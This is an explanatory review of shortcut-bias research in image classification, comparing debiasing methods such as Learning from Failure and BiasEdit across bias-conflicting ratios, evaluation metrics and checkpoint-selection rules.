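Many papers report only bias-conflicting accuracy for BFFHQ. Hong and colleagues explain that half of an unbiased BFFHQ test set is bias-aligned, and a biased classifier can get that half right, which inflates its score. They use unbiased test sets for coloured digits and corrupted photographs, where only a tenth of the images are bias-aligned.

A method can appear to help when a paper reports conflicting accuracy but not when it reports unbiased accuracy. At a bias-conflicting ratio of 0.5%, Lee and colleagues found that Learning from Failure raised conflicting accuracy on BFFHQ from 48.78% to 52.52%. Unbiased accuracy fell from 73.46% to 73.07%, because implied aligned accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.6%.

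Labels can hide the difference between these measures. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports 53.27% for ordinary training on a BFFHQ test set that it calls "unbiased" but describes as containing only bias-conflicting faces. That score is therefore comparable to Lee and colleagues' 48.78%, not their 73.46%.

"Unbiased" accuracy can mean different things even within one table. If a paper reports unbiased accuracy $U$, bias-aligned accuracy $A$ and bias-conflicting accuracy $C$, the share of aligned test images is $(U - C)/(A - C)$. In the 2022 results of Lee and colleagues, this share is 10% for coloured digits but 50% for BAR, a set of action photographs with six classes. A classifier that used only the place would score 50% on that BAR test set, compared with about 17% if actions and places were independent.

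### Checking published figures

The same arithmetic can reveal mistakes in how a test set is described. Wang and colleagues describe their Colored MNIST test set as half aligned and half conflicting. On such a set, Nam and colleagues' ordinary network would score 64% instead of 35%, and any network that got all the aligned digits right would score at least 50%. But Wang and colleagues report 32.22% for ordinary training at a ratio of 0.5%. If one test digit in ten were aligned instead, that score would imply a conflicting accuracy of about 25%, close to what other papers found. The description is therefore probably wrong, and the score is comparable with the others.

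Reported spreads should also be consistent with each other. If aligned accuracy stays at 100% in every run, unbiased accuracy on ten classes should vary 0.9 times as much as conflicting accuracy. This holds for ordinary training in Nam and colleagues' digit results when 1%, 2% or 5% of the training images conflict with the bias. At 0.5%, they report a spread of 1.44 points for conflicting accuracy but only 0.13 for unbiased accuracy. The expected value is 1.30, so the 0.13 may have a misplaced decimal point.

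A more serious discrepancy appears in their appendix, which varies how easy the cue is to learn at a ratio of 1%. Taken at face value, the figures for the first of the four difficulty levels imply impossible aligned accuracies:

| Dataset and method, level 1 | Unbiased | Conflicting | Aligned (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure | 75.91% | 68.03% | 147% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (snow and fog), ordinary training | 35.37% | 44.23% | −44% |
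| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (snow and fog), HEX | 23.92% | 35.50% | −80% |

Rounding can't account for errors this large. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 figures for ordinary training at levels 2 and 3 are possible but odd, because they imply aligned accuracies between 37% and 69% for networks whose training images were 99% aligned. The level 4 figures, which match the main results, imply 98% to 99%. The unbiased and conflicting scores for the lower levels may come from different runs or test sets, or one of the tables may contain copying errors. Either way, the two measures can't be combined at those levels, and comparisons between levels need caution.

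### The accuracy gap and the equality-of-opportunity ratio

Some papers summarise a classifier's dependence on the cue as the accuracy gap, which is aligned minus conflicting accuracy, $A - C$. For ordinary training at a ratio of 0.5%, Lee and colleagues report a gap of 72.94 points on coloured digits and 49.36 on BFFHQ. With $K$ classes, unbiased accuracy equals conflicting accuracy plus $1/K$ of the gap, so the same gap adds five times as much to the unbiased score with two classes as with ten.

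Their second measure comes from research on fairness. Equality of opportunity requires a classifier to recognise members of a class equally often whatever their value of the bias attribute. Lee and colleagues turn this into a ratio:

$$\text{E.O.} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B=0,\, Y=1)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B=1,\, Y=1)}.$$

Here $Y=1$ means an image belongs to the class, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the classifier assigns it to the class, and $B$ is the bias attribute. In the digit and face results, the ratio is close to conflicting accuracy divided by aligned accuracy. The ratio is 0.27 for digits and 0.50 for faces when the bias-conflicting ratio is 0.5%.

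A perfect classifier and one that guesses at random both have a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1, so both measures need to be reported with an accuracy. Lee and colleagues also propose the harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy for choosing between models. A higher ratio is not always better, because a value above 1 means that the classifier does worse on aligned images than on conflicting ones. When Li and colleagues coloured the background instead of the digit, Learning from Failure scored 42.98% on aligned images and 61.37% on conflicting ones at a bias-conflicting ratio of 0.5%. Dividing the second accuracy by the first gives 1.43. Colour still affected this network's accuracy, but in the opposite direction from its effect under ordinary training.

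### What an average over 90 combinations hides

When calculated from $A$ and $C$, the gap and the ratio pool the 90 conflicting combinations of digit and colour. Like conflicting accuracy, they can therefore hide a combination on which the network fails completely, which worst-group accuracy would show.

But worst-group accuracy is noisy when there are so many groups. A balanced test set of 10,000 digits has only 100 images in each of the 100 groups. If a network's true accuracy were 63% in every group, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of nearly five points, and the lowest of the 100 would typically be around 51%, even though no group was weaker than the others.

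In CelebA, blond hair and gender define four groups. Li and colleagues report that ordinary training averaged 79.8% accuracy across these groups but reached only 37.9% in the worst one, so the other three averaged about 94%. DebiAN raised the average by only 4.2 points, to 84.0%, but raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points, to 52.9%.

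## How do results change with the ratio and with the ease of the cue?

An ordinary network gets 27% of conflicting test digits right when 0.5% of the coloured digits in its training set conflict with the colour cue, and 92% right when 20% conflict. Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to the training images that a biased auxiliary network gets wrong, is 32 points ahead of ordinary training at the lower ratio and two points behind at the higher one. The ease of the cue matters too. At a ratio of 1%, moving the colour from the digit to the background lowers an ordinary network's accuracy on conflicting digits from 19% to 5%.

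### How Learning from Failure works

Nam and colleagues based the method on what they saw when they tracked training loss separately for aligned and conflicting images. The loss on aligned images soon fell almost to zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first, because the network was learning a rule that gives the wrong answer on them, and fell only once the aligned loss was near zero. An image that a network gets badly wrong early in training is therefore probably a conflicting one.

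The method trains two networks side by side. The auxiliary network $f_B$ should learn only the cue, and the corrected network $f_D$ should learn the target. To keep $f_B$ biased, they train it with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that other researchers had designed for data with wrong labels:

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}.$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1, which they fix at 0.7. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $-\log p_y$, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The gradient with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ shows what a larger $q$ does:

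$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{GCE} = p_y^{\,q}\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CE}.$$

Each image's usual gradient is multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.96 when that probability is 95% and 0.04 when it is 1%. The auxiliary network therefore keeps learning from images that fit its early rule and learns very little from the exceptions.

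Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Update $f_B$ on the batch with generalised cross-entropy.
3. Compare the two networks' losses on each image and compute the weight $W = \mathrm{CE}_B / (\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D)$.
4. Update $f_D$ with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

In practice they smooth each image's loss over time, because the loss at a single step is noisy.

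The method fails if the auxiliary network, $f_B$, isn't biased enough. When Nam and colleagues trained $f_B$ with ordinary cross-entropy, unbiased accuracy on coloured digits at a ratio of 1% was 49.90%, no better than the 50.34% of ordinary training. With generalised cross-entropy, it was 74.01%. When trained with ordinary cross-entropy, $f_B$ learns some digit shapes as well as the colours, so its loss on many conflicting digits drops, which lowers their weights.

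### How much weight do the conflicting images get?

Suppose the auxiliary network has a loss of 0.05 on every aligned image and 4 on every conflicting one, while the corrected network has a loss of 0.5 on both. These losses are invented and stay fixed, which real ones do not. An aligned image then has a weight of $0.05/0.55 \approx 0.09$, and a conflicting image has a weight of $4/4.5 \approx 0.89$. If $r$ is the bias-conflicting ratio, conflicting images carry this share of the total weight:

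$$\frac{0.89\,r}{0.89\,r + 0.09\,(1-r)}.$$

| Bias-conflicting ratio | Conflicting share of total weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 71% |

Each conflicting image counts almost ten times as much as an aligned one, but when conflicting images make up only 0.5% of the data, colour still predicts the digit in 95% of the weighted data. When they make up 20%, the same weights raise their share to 71%, still below the 90% at which ten colours carry no information about the digit. With two classes, as in the BFFHQ faces, the cue carries no information at 50%, so a 71% share would make it predict the wrong class more often than the right one.

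The shares depend heavily on the auxiliary network's loss on aligned images. If that loss falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the conflicting share rises to 69% at a ratio of 0.5% and to 99% at a ratio of 20%. At 20%, the corrected network learns almost nothing from the aligned images, which make up four fifths of its training data.

### The first sweep, from 5% down to 0.5%

In 2020 Nam and colleagues tested four ratios. These are their conflicting accuracies on coloured digits and on the snow-and-fog version of Corrupted CIFAR-10:

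| Ratio | Digits, ordinary | Digits, Learning from Failure | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.17% | 85.77% | 39.42% | 59.62% |
| 2% | 58.13% | 80.67% | 22.65% | 48.69% |
| 1% | 44.83% | 74.19% | 14.24% | 39.55% |
| 0.5% | 28.15% | 63.49% | 10.50% | 28.61% |

On digits, the advantage of Learning from Failure grows steadily as conflicting images become rarer, from 11 points to 35. On photographs, it peaks at 26 points at a ratio of 2% and shrinks to 18 at 0.5%. This is probably because 0.5% of 50,000 photographs is only about 25 conflicting images per class, and reweighting them cannot add variety. A network may learn something about the shape of a 7 from 25 examples, but much less about what horses look like.

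Learning from Failure beat ordinary training on conflicting accuracy in every row, though its implied aligned accuracy was lower. The sweep stopped at 5% conflicting images, so it doesn't show whether the advantage lasts when they are more common.

### At 20%, ordinary training catches up

A 2022 comparison by Lee and colleagues, revised in 2023, extended the range to 20%. They ran each of nine methods, including ordinary training, five times. The table gives bias-conflicting accuracy for three of them. ReBias trains a classifier to be statistically independent of a second network, which sees only small patches of the image and so tends to pick up colour and texture.

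| Ratio | Digits, ordinary | Digits, Learning from Failure | Digits, ReBias | BFFHQ, ordinary | BFFHQ, Learning from Failure | BFFHQ, ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27.04% | 59.05% | 12.56% | 48.78% | 52.52% | 54.52% |
| 1% | 44.11% | 74.88% | 23.06% | 57.26% | 60.72% | 63.00% |
| 2% | 63.05% | 81.58% | 40.97% | 64.32% | 67.48% | 73.56% |
| 5% | 79.48% | 85.44% | 70.25% | 80.32% | 69.38% | 84.98% |
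| 20% | 92.01% | 89.95% | 90.80% | 92.92% | 81.36% | 94.44% |

Ordinary training had the highest bias-conflicting accuracy of the nine methods on digits at a 20% ratio. It led the runner-up by only 0.6 points, less than the spread between runs, but it led Learning from Failure by two points, with spreads of 0.3 and 0.7 points.

On faces, ordinary training overtakes Learning from Failure at a lower ratio. Learning from Failure was three or four points ahead up to a ratio of 2%, but 11 points behind at 5% and 12 behind at 20%. On unbiased accuracy, which includes the aligned faces, it trailed ordinary training at every ratio, with 83.59% against 95.47% at 20%. The 2026 sweep by Seo and colleagues gave similar results on faces. The two methods were level on conflicting faces at 1% (54.64% for Learning from Failure and 54.54% for ordinary training), and ordinary training led at 5% (76.88% to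 72.60%). On digits, Learning from Failure was ahead by ten points or more at both ratios.

On digits, ReBias did worse than ordinary training at every ratio, but on faces it had the best unbiased accuracy of the nine methods at every ratio. A ranking from one dataset at one ratio is therefore weak evidence of how the methods will rank on another dataset.

The reversal at 20% is less clear on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds, where photographs of birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds and the background is the cue, Learning from Failure was still slightly more accurate on conflicting images (72.04% against 69.47%) but had lower unbiased accuracy (72.94% against 79.23%). On the BAR action photographs, the difference between the two methods was within the variation between runs.

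On Waterbirds, SoftCon, which uses features from a biased network to pick out conflicting images, had an unbiased accuracy between 77.7% and 78.1% at every ratio, even with only 24 conflicting training images. This stability may not mean that SoftCon separated bird from background at all. About 77% of the pictures in the original Waterbirds dataset show landbirds, so a classifier that labelled nearly every bird "landbird" would produce similar scores.

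### Is a dataset at 20% still biased?

Lee and colleagues argue that data with 20% conflicting images still has bias to correct, because ordinary training leaves a gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. At that ratio, the gap was 7.3 points on digits, 5.1 on BFFHQ, 9.1 on BAR and 19.5 on Waterbirds. At the lowest ratio for each dataset, the gaps ranged from 33 to 73 points.

The remaining gaps are good evidence that the cue still influences ordinary networks, but correcting for the bias may do more harm than good. A network with 92.77% unbiased accuracy on digits has little room to improve, and a method that discounts most of the training data can easily lower accuracy by more than the possible gain. Waterbirds leaves much more room for improvement, but the best unbiased score at 20% was 79.74%, half a point above ordinary training.

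### Why the share of conflicting images matters

Zhao and colleagues, in their work on gradient alignment, measured how strongly each kind of image pushes on the network during training. For cross-entropy, the size of an image's gradient at the network's output is

$$g(x, y) = 2 - 2\,p(y \mid x),$$

so an image pushes hard when the network gives its correct label a low probability. At the start of training all images push about equally, and the conflicting share of the total push is simply the ratio. In ordinary training, Zhao and colleagues found, the aligned images overwhelm the others at this stage and the network quickly becomes biased.

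As a hypothetical example, suppose the network has learned the colour rule and gives the correct label a probability of 99% on aligned digits and 1% on conflicting ones. The gradient is then 0.02 for each aligned digit and 1.98 for each conflicting one. At a ratio of 0.5%, conflicting digits supply about a third of the total gradient. At 20%, they supply 96%, so training pushes strongly against the colour rule.

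The number of bias-conflicting images also matters. A network can memorise 300 of them individually and keep the colour rule for everything else. Memorising 9,000 is harder, so learning shapes becomes the better way to reduce the loss.

Memorisation also explains why fixed weights aren't enough. Zhao and colleagues gave conflicting digits a constant extra weight based on how rare they were. Unbiased accuracy rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then gradually declined. Once the network had memorised the few conflicting digits, their gradients shrank towards zero, so the extra weight had little effect. Changing the size of the weight did not stop the decline.

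Their remedy recalculates the balance at every step. It multiplies the loss on aligned images by

$$r^t = \frac{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} \big[1 - p(y \mid x)\big]}{\gamma \sum_{\text{aligned}} \big[1 - p(y \mid x)\big]},$$

where both sums run over the current batch and $\gamma$ is a setting that tilts the balance. With $\gamma = 1$, the two kinds of image push equally hard throughout training. As the network memorises the conflicting digits, the method turns down the aligned ones to match. On coloured digits this kept unbiased accuracy high and stable, where the fixed weights had let it decline.

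Learning from Failure has only part of this protection. When $f_D$ memorises a conflicting image, $\mathrm{CE}_D$ approaches zero and the weight $W$ approaches its maximum of 1, but the gradient that $W$ multiplies has already vanished.

The sweeps on digits and faces keep the training set at about the same size, so the ratio and the number of conflicting images fall together, and these sweeps can't separate their effects. In BAR, Lee and colleagues kept 1,493 aligned photographs and raised the number of conflicting ones from 13 to 370, which also changes both. Removing aligned images while keeping the conflicting ones fixed would separate the two effects.

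### What if no training image conflicts?

At a ratio of 0%, the training data contains no conflicting images, so methods that depend on finding them have none to use. Seo and colleagues tested nine methods in this setting. The table shows results for five of them, with checkpoints chosen on validation data with the same bias as the training data. DeNetDM relies on differences between deep and shallow networks, and SelecMix blends pairs of training images.

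| Method | Digits, aligned | Digits, conflicting | BFFHQ, aligned | BFFHQ, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.96% | 0.56% | 99.32% | 37.96% |
| Learning from Failure | 99.98% | 1.13% | 97.88% | 39.52% |
| DeNetDM | 100.00% | 0.01% | 99.07% | 49.13% |
| SelecMix | 99.93% | 2.22% | 92.20% | 39.20% |
| BiasEdit | 96.62% | 91.28% | 98.93% | 62.46% |

On digits, every method except BiasEdit scored below 3% on conflicting images. If every 7 in the training set is green and nothing else is, the labels "7" and "green" apply to the same images, and the same set with renamed labels could be used to train a colour classifier. No calculation on those images and labels can determine which classifier the user wants, so what these methods learn depends on the network's tendency to use simple features.

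To separate cue from target, a method needs information from somewhere else. BiasEdit gets it from three sources:

- **The name of each class.** The researchers tell the system that the target is, say, "young", and it excludes that word from the list of possible cues.
- **A vision-language model.** It describes each image in keywords, drawing on what it learned elsewhere about colours, people and backgrounds. For each class, BiasEdit keeps the keywords that make the class more likely, then picks the one with the highest mutual information, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the class.
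- **An image-editing model.** It can alter one attribute while leaving most of the picture alone.

BiasEdit adds two edited copies of every training image, one with the cue changed and one with the class changed. If all the edits succeed, two thirds of the new training set is bias-conflicting. The "0%" in the results therefore refers to the original data, and BiasEdit's classifier trains on far more conflicting images than any classifier in the earlier sweeps.

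Extra data isn't the main reason for the gain, since the mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy on digits fell only from 93.95% to 92.70% when Seo and colleagues cut the edited dataset back to its original size. The kind of edit mattered more. Adding only the cue-edited digits gave a mean of 94.40%, while adding only the class-edited digits gave 63.10%, perhaps because the editor recolours a digit more reliably than it redraws a 3 as an 8. On Waterbirds, class edits helped more than cue edits (72.02% against 66.87%).

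Choosing the cue by mutual information could pick the wrong keyword on other data, because a keyword that predicts the class well may describe the target itself, and statistics alone can't rule that out. For the digit 1, the top keyword was "orange", the planted colour, but the third was "thin", which describes the shape of a 1.

Methods other than BiasEdit become much more accurate with a few real conflicting images. On digits, SelecMix's accuracy rose from 2.22% at a ratio of 0% to 73.54% at 1% and 89.46% at 5%. BiasEdit stayed between 91% and 93% at all three ratios because it makes its own conflicting images.

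### Two cues with different ratios

When training images carry two cues, their ratios influence which one a network uses. Li and colleagues varied this in Multi-Color MNIST, the digits with two background colours. The right-hand colour always conflicted with the digit in 5% of training images, while the ratio for the left-hand colour ranged from 0.5% to 5%. Ordinary training gave these accuracies on test digits where just one colour conflicts:

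| Ratio for the left-hand colour | Only left conflicts | Only right conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 27.5% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 64.4% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 87.0% | 91.1% |

With a left-hand ratio of 0.5%, the network follows the left-hand colour almost completely and hardly reacts to the right-hand one. When the two cues are equally reliable, a conflict in only one has a limited effect on accuracy, because the other still indicates the correct digit. When both conflict, accuracy is only 26.0%.

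Learning from Failure shifted the network's dependence from the left-hand colour to the right-hand colour. At a left-hand ratio of 1%, its accuracy was 98.6% when only the left-hand colour conflicted with the digit and 4.7% when only the right-hand colour did. Its auxiliary network had learned only the left-hand colour, so the method gave more weight to digits whose left-hand colour conflicted. The right-hand colour matched the digit in 95% of those, and the corrected network learned that cue.

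With both ratios at 5%, accuracy when only the right-hand colour conflicted averaged 71.1% over three runs. The standard deviation was 33.7 points because the auxiliary network happened to pick up different colours in different runs.

### Harmful and harmless biases

The ratio alone doesn't determine how much a cue hurts. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased data gives lower unbiased accuracy than training on data without the correlation, and benign if it doesn't. They tested this by swapping the target and bias attributes, as in the digit and colour experiment described earlier, and did the same for both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. All the biased training sets here have a ratio of 1%:

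| Target | Bias | After biased training | After unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Object | Corruption (snow and fog) | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corruption (snow and fog) | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Object | Corruption (noise and blur) | 21.07% | 79.65% |
| Corruption (noise and blur) | Object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

In every pair, the correlation greatly reduces accuracy when one attribute is the target and barely affects it when the other is. Nam and colleagues conclude that a network adopts whichever attribute is easier to learn. Their loss curves support this, since under a harmless bias the losses on aligned and conflicting images were almost indistinguishable throughout training.

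The explanation lacks a separate measure of how easy an attribute is. Models trained on unbiased data classify colours and corruptions more accurately than digits and objects, which fits the explanation, but a stricter test would be to predict the outcome for a new pair of attributes before training on the biased data.

How harmful a bias is also depends on the ratio. In the sweep by Lee and colleagues, colour was very harmful at a ratio of 0.5% but only mildly harmful at 20%, with the same digits and the same kind of network.

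On BFFHQ, the cue (gender) and the target (age) are closer in difficulty. Even when gender predicted age perfectly in training, the ordinary network of Seo and colleagues got the age right on 38% of conflicting faces. It must have learned something about age, although gender alone was enough to fit the training data. Learning from Failure relies on the cue being much easier than the target, which may be why it helps so little on faces. If the target is easier, the auxiliary network learns the target, and the method gives extra weight to images that are hard for other reasons.

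### Colour noise and corruption severity

Nam and colleagues also varied the cue, at a ratio of 1%. On digits, the unbiased accuracy of ordinary training stayed between 49.7% and 51.0% at all four levels of colour noise. The ten colours were probably easy to tell apart at every level, so reducing the noise made little difference. Li and Vasconcelos, however, found that colour variation had a strong effect, with accuracy on grey digits near chance at the settings with the least variation.

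Under ordinary training, unbiased accuracy fell as the corruption became more severe, from 35.37% at the mildest level to 22.72% at the most severe on the snow-and-fog version, and from 32.00% to 20.71% on the noise-and-blur version. The paper says that a less difficult bias does more harm, but then reports that networks become more biased as the "difficulty" increases. The numbers make sense if level 4 is the most severe corruption and therefore the easiest cue.

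A stronger corruption also makes the object harder to recognise, which would lower accuracy even without bias, but this can't fully explain the drop. At the most severe snow-and-fog level, biased training reached 28% of the accuracy of unbiased training (22.72% against 80.00%). At the mildest level, it reached at least 35%, even if unbiased training had classified every image correctly. This comparison is tentative because the paper's unbiased and bias-conflicting scores for the milder levels are inconsistent with each other.

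### Colour on the digit or on the background

Li and colleagues ran the same methods on two versions of Colored MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with coloured backgrounds. The table shows bias-conflicting accuracy for methods including PGI and their own, DebiAN.

| Ratio and place of colour | Ordinary | Learning from Failure | PGI | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, digit | 7.92% | 57.11% | 27.01% | 24.83% |
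| 0.5%, background | 1.98% | 61.37% | 9.95% | 20.94% |
| 1%, digit | 18.73% | 67.20% | 41.88% | 43.33% |
| 1%, background | 5.43% | 67.94% | 12.89% | 42.57% |
| 2%, digit | 39.23% | 78.23% | 57.46% | 55.46% |
| 2%, background | 21.84% | 80.28% | 18.06% | 53.41% |
| 5%, digit | 70.99% | 82.37% | 70.63% | 73.04% |
| 5%, background | 55.14% | 81.67% | 33.90% | 70.70% |

With ordinary training, moving the colour from the digit to the background lowers accuracy about as much as halving the number of conflicting images. The network scored 21.84% with coloured backgrounds and 2% conflicting images, close to the 18.73% it scored with coloured digits and 1% conflicting images. This is consistent with the background being an easier cue, since it covers a larger area and its position is fixed.

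PGI is the method most affected by where the colour is. It was competitive with DebiAN on coloured digits, but on coloured backgrounds it did worse than ordinary training at ratios of 2% and 5%. Li and colleagues suspect that PGI is too sensitive to its settings, which they did not retune. Learning from Failure and DebiAN changed by only a few points between digits and backgrounds, though Learning from Failure's bias-conflicting accuracy again came with much lower bias-aligned accuracy.

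### Network architecture

How easy a cue is also depends on the network. Researchers usually train a small multilayer perceptron, in which every pixel has its own weights, on coloured digits, but some use a network with four convolutional layers. Lee and colleagues ran their nine methods with both. They preferred the perceptron because it trains faster and the methods' scores differed more clearly with it at three of the five ratios. Neither reason establishes which network depends more on colour.

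The choice of auxiliary network affects Learning from Failure more. Lee and colleagues kept ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, as the corrected network on BFFHQ and tried three auxiliary networks. The ratio was apparently 1%, since the ResNet-18 scores match their main results at that ratio.

| Auxiliary network | Its accuracy gap on validation faces | Corrected network, unbiased | Corrected network, conflicting |
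|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 39.3 points | 80.47% | 66.56% |
| Four convolutional layers | 37.5 points | 80.75% | 64.44% |
| ResNet-18 | 25.5 points | 73.37% | 60.72% |

A smaller auxiliary network was more biased, and using it raised the corrected network's score on the unbiased test by about seven points, above the 78.05% that ordinary training scored at this ratio. Part of the method's poor results on faces therefore comes from an auxiliary network powerful enough to learn age as well as gender. The gaps are rough because the validation set contains only 20 conflicting faces, but the test scores come from 2,000 images and five runs.

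Pretraining may matter too. On BAR, Lee and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With only 13 conflicting images in the training set, ordinary training reached 64.79% accuracy on conflicting test images in a six-class task. On BFFHQ, they started from random weights, and accuracy on conflicting test images was 57.26% in a two-class task, with 180 conflicting images in the training set. The datasets differ in other ways, but a network that already recognises people and objects can rely less on the background to tell climbing from diving.

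## How much do tuning and checkpoint choice move the scores?

On coloured digits with a bias-conflicting ratio of 1%, one method gets either 25% or 72% of conflicting test digits right, depending on which checkpoint researchers keep. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through training. Researchers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the network doesn't learn during training. They normally make both choices by comparing accuracy on a validation set, but a validation set drawn at random from biased training data has the same bias.

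### Why average validation accuracy favours the shortcut

At a ratio of 0.5%, Lee and colleagues' Colored MNIST validation set contains 4,970 aligned digits and 30 conflicting ones. A network that loses one point of aligned accuracy gets about 50 more digits wrong. Even if it went from getting all 30 conflicting digits wrong to getting them all right, its average accuracy would fall. A checkpoint that has started to learn shapes can therefore easily score below one that only follows colour.

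Lee and colleagues found that several papers, including Learning from Failure and their own 2021 paper, did not state how they chose models. The EnD paper used a validation set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images. Building such a set requires bias labels for the training data and leaves fewer of the scarce conflicting images for training. BFFHQ at 0.5% has only 100 conflicting faces in training and validation combined, so a balanced validation set of 100 faces would use half of them.

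Other researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images. This leaks test labels into model selection. The reported score is the highest of many checkpoints' scores, so it tends to overstate accuracy on new images.

### The Align-Conflict score

Lee and colleagues propose choosing models by the harmonic mean of aligned accuracy $A$ and conflicting accuracy $C$, both measured on the biased validation set:

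$$\text{Align-Conflict score} = \frac{2 \cdot A \cdot C}{A + C}.$$

Ordinary training on digits with 0.5% bias-conflicting examples gives roughly 100% aligned and 28% conflicting accuracy, a harmonic mean of about 44. Learning from Failure gives roughly 62.5% and 63.5%, a harmonic mean of about 63. The arithmetic mean would rank ordinary training slightly higher, at 64 to 63.

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower accuracy. A small gain in $C$ raises it $(A/C)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in $A$. This ratio is about 13 for the first network and about 1 for the second. With ten classes, the harmonic mean can still rank networks differently from unbiased accuracy. A network with 100% aligned and 50% conflicting accuracy has a harmonic mean of 67, higher than the second network's 63, but its unbiased accuracy is 55%, compared with 63.4% for the second network.

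Lee and colleagues chose hyperparameters and checkpoints for nine methods, first by average validation accuracy and then by the Align-Conflict score. These are the mean conflicting test accuracies under the two rules:

| Ratio | Digits, average | Digits, Align-Conflict | BFFHQ, average | BFFHQ, Align-Conflict | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, Align-Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.3% | 35.2% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 33.3% | 52.1% |
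| 1% | 39.5% | 51.1% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 36.1% | 54.8% |
| 2% | 58.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 34.4% | 54.9% |
| 5% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 42.8% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 65.1% | 69.9% |

At 0.5%, the new rule adds 11 points of bias-conflicting accuracy on digits and 19 on Waterbirds, but almost nothing on faces. On Waterbirds, the implied aligned accuracy fell from about 88% to 81%, though unbiased accuracy rose from 60.8% to 66.4%. These figures are averages over nine methods, so they don't show which methods gained most or whether the ranking changed.

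Tuning or choosing a checkpoint by bias-conflicting accuracy requires a bias label for every validation image. For BFFHQ that means labelling 2,000 faces, far fewer than the 18,000 in the training set, but someone still has to know what the bias is. If the validation set has no bias-conflicting images, the score can't be calculated.

Methods described as working without bias labels may still depend on them for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares a range of methods, some of which train without group labels, and uses worst-group accuracy to pick each method's final checkpoint. This treats the methods equally, but the scores don't show how a method would perform for someone without group labels.

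### Letting the test set pick the checkpoint

Seo and colleagues measured how much checkpoint choice matters by reporting results for two checkpoints. One had the best accuracy on a random 20% of the training images, held out for validation. The other had the best conflicting test accuracy, which they say was the selection rule in several earlier papers. Each cell below gives conflicting accuracy, then aligned accuracy, averaged over three runs. DFA, the 2021 method of Lee and colleagues, swaps target and bias features between images. In Dogs & Cats, the cue is fur brightness.

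| Dataset and method | 1%, chosen on validation | 1%, chosen on conflicting test | 5%, chosen on validation | 5%, chosen on conflicting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 37.8% / 99.8% | 40.6% / 99.8% | 76.8% / 99.4% | 77.3% / 99.4% |
| Digits, Learning from Failure | 50.4% / 94.7% | 71.0% / 82.3% | 86.9% / 96.2% | 88.5% / 93.2% |
| Digits, DFA | 25.2% / 97.1% | 72.5% / 88.5% | 85.7% / 96.6% | 87.3% / 94.9% |
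| BFFHQ, ordinary | 54.5% / 99.2% | 58.8% / 98.8% | 76.9% / 99.2% | 80.8% / 98.7% |
| BFFHQ, Learning from Failure | 54.6% / 91.6% | 65.7% / 77.0% | 72.6% / 89.8% | 79.0% / 82.7% |
| Dogs & Cats, ordinary | 27.3% / 96.8% | 37.9% / 93.4% | 56.6% / 96.0% | 59.9% / 95.5% |
| Dogs & Cats, SelecMix | 41.1% / 65.4% | 88.2% / 22.8% | 40.4% / 60.3% | 89.4% / 21.5% |
| Dogs & Cats, BiasEdit | 63.0% / 97.1% | 71.8% / 94.0% | 77.7% / 97.2% | 83.0% / 91.3% |

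The choice of checkpoint can reverse a ranking. On digits with 1% conflicting images, DFA's conflicting accuracy is 13 points below that of ordinary training when the checkpoint is chosen by validation accuracy, but 32 points above it when the checkpoint is chosen by accuracy on the conflicting test images. At 5%, the two rules give nearly the same result for DFA, perhaps because the validation set contains more conflicting digits and most checkpoints have learned to use shape to some extent.

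On faces at 1%, Learning from Failure ties with ordinary training on conflicting accuracy, but it leads by seven points when the checkpoint is chosen by accuracy on the conflicting test images. That choice also lowers its aligned accuracy by almost 15 points, which leaves its mean of the two accuracies at 71.4%, against 78.8% for ordinary training.

SelecMix on Dogs & Cats is a more extreme case. At a ratio of 1%, its test-selected checkpoint gets 88% of conflicting images right but only 23% of aligned ones. Random guessing would get half of each, so the network still relies on fur brightness, but in reverse. If a paper reported only the conflicting accuracy, SelecMix would look far better than ordinary training, although the mean of its two accuracies is lower (55.5% against 65.7%).

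Checkpoint choice may also explain some disagreements between papers. For Learning from Failure on digits at 1%, Lee and colleagues report a conflicting accuracy of 74.9%, while Seo and colleagues report 50.4% with validation-selected checkpoints. Selecting checkpoints on the test set raises the latter to 71.0%, which closes most of the gap. The two groups also used different training settings, which could account for some of the rest.

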